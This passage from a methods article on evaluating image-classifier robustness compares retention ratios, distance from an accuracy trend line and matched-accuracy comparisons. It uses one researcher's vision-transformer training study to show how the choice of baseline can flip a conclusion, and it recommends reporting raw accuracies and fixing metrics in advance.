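| OOD accuracy on sketches | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Retention | 39.6% | 44.5% |
| OOD accuracy predicted by the line | 21.6% | 37.0% |
| Points above the line | 11.1 | 2.4 |

Retention improved because OOD accuracy rose by 20% in relative terms and ID accuracy by only 7%. But the line is steep, with a slope of about 1.7 on the probit scale, and it predicts a gain of 15 points on sketches for six more points of ID accuracy. The network gained about seven, so it ended up less far above the line even though it became more accurate on both tests.

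Neither baseline isolates the effect of training length. The line is steep partly because it joins two groups that differ in how they were trained. Fine-tuned networks start with a pretrained teacher's weights, which may improve accuracy on sketches beyond the effect of higher ID accuracy. If so, the line overstates the OOD gain to expect from higher ID accuracy alone. The first prediction is also an extrapolation, because every network used to draw the line had an ID accuracy of at least 84.6%.

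Retention instead assumes that OOD accuracy is proportional to ID accuracy. As *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis* explains, dividing by a second variable corrects for it only if the two variables are proportional. Otherwise, the ratio can differ between groups just because the second variable does. ID and OOD accuracy are far from proportional here. The average random-start network scored 84.9% on ID images and 26.7% on sketches. The fine-tuned networks averaged 89.1% on ID images, so proportionality would predict 28.0% on sketches, but they scored 39.1%.

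Raw accuracy is a more direct way to choose between the shorter and longer runs. Continuing this run to 300 epochs raised its accuracy by about seven points on sketches and about nine on ImageNetV2, so a user would prefer the longer run on either test.

Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained networks lose effective robustness late in fine-tuning. Ponnock does not present Ponnock's own correlation of +0.978 as contradicting this, because Andreassen and colleagues measured distance from a trend. By that measure, Ponnock's networks also decline with longer training.

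Ponnock describes the trend calculation as a sensitivity check because 24 networks with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few, and too alike, to establish a trend. The correlation was negative for all three sets of reference networks, but these results are not independent because every set includes the same six fine-tuned and random-start networks. They are good evidence that the correlation's sign depends on the definition, but weak evidence of how robust any of these networks would look against a trend fitted to a wide range of models.

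### Reporting the parts of a ratio

The simplest safeguard is again to publish the accuracies behind each score. For best-layer retention, these must include OOD accuracy at the best layer, which is the denominator and cannot be inferred from ID accuracy.

Another option is to use the same denominator for every level of the training factor. With augmentation, the smallest ViT's best layer reached about 33.8% on 32 × 32 images. Dividing both penultimate-layer accuracies by that number gives 96% for small images and 136% for large ones. The 136% no longer measures the strength of the tunnel in the large-image network, but the two figures preserve the 41% relative gain in OOD accuracy that separate denominators hid.

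### Comparing models with equal ID accuracy

Retention, points lost and distance from a trend all rank two models in the same order if the models have the same ID accuracy, because each metric then depends only on OOD accuracy. Alignment also gives that order as long as ID accuracy is above chance. A comparison of best-layer retention would require networks with the same OOD accuracy at their best layers, so matching ID accuracy is not enough.

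Ponnock saved each network every five epochs, which made it possible to compare fine-tuned and attention-copying networks at nearly equal ID accuracy. At about 88%, the highest level that both kinds reached, the three differences in retention were +0.4, −0.3 and +0.5 percentage points. This supports the conclusion that the two methods are almost equally robust at this scale once training is long enough. The comparison doesn't depend on choosing between a ratio and a trend.

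Matching networks on ID accuracy also has weaknesses. At an ID accuracy of about 82.5%, the retention of the three attention-copying networks ranged from 43.7% to 48.0%, so a comparison based on one seed could have favoured either method. Networks with nearly equal ID accuracy can also be at different stages of training. Two versions of one fine-tuned network had ID accuracies of 87.1% and 87.2% but differed by two points in retention. One had completed a short training schedule, and the other was partway through a longer one.

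Like effective robustness, a matched comparison leaves out any benefit that a factor brings by raising ID accuracy, so it should be reported alongside the change in raw OOD accuracy.

### Trying several baselines and choosing one in advance

Recalculating a result with other baselines shows whether the conclusion depends on the baseline. It did when Shi and colleagues switched between two ID test sets and when Navarro and colleagues compared quality with stability. If the sign of an effect changes between baselines, researchers should name the baseline when they state the result. Ponnock's result would then read "longer training raised the share of accuracy retained but reduced the distance above the trend", without a general claim about robustness.

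The alternative baselines should respond differently to the training factor. A ratio, a trend line and a matched comparison together make a stronger test than three trend lines fitted to overlapping groups of models, because a flaw in the shared models can affect all three lines.

Researchers who try several baselines may be tempted to keep the most flattering one. In the example at the start of this section, someone who chose the metric after seeing the results could report that the same change in training helped, did nothing or did harm. Ponnock reduced this freedom by fixing several decisions before training, including the stopping rule, the smallest retention gap that would count (one percentage point), and the use of both final and matched comparisons. The code used only ID accuracy to select which version of each network to test, and Ponnock ran each selected version on the shifted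 test sets only once.

Choosing a baseline in advance prevents selective reporting, but the baseline may still be a poor one. Ponnock chose retention from the start and found the change of sign only through an unplanned check during the final review. The paper labels that check as unplanned and lists the other changes made during the study, such as doubling the fine-tuning schedule from 100 to 200 epochs because accuracy was still rising at epoch 100.
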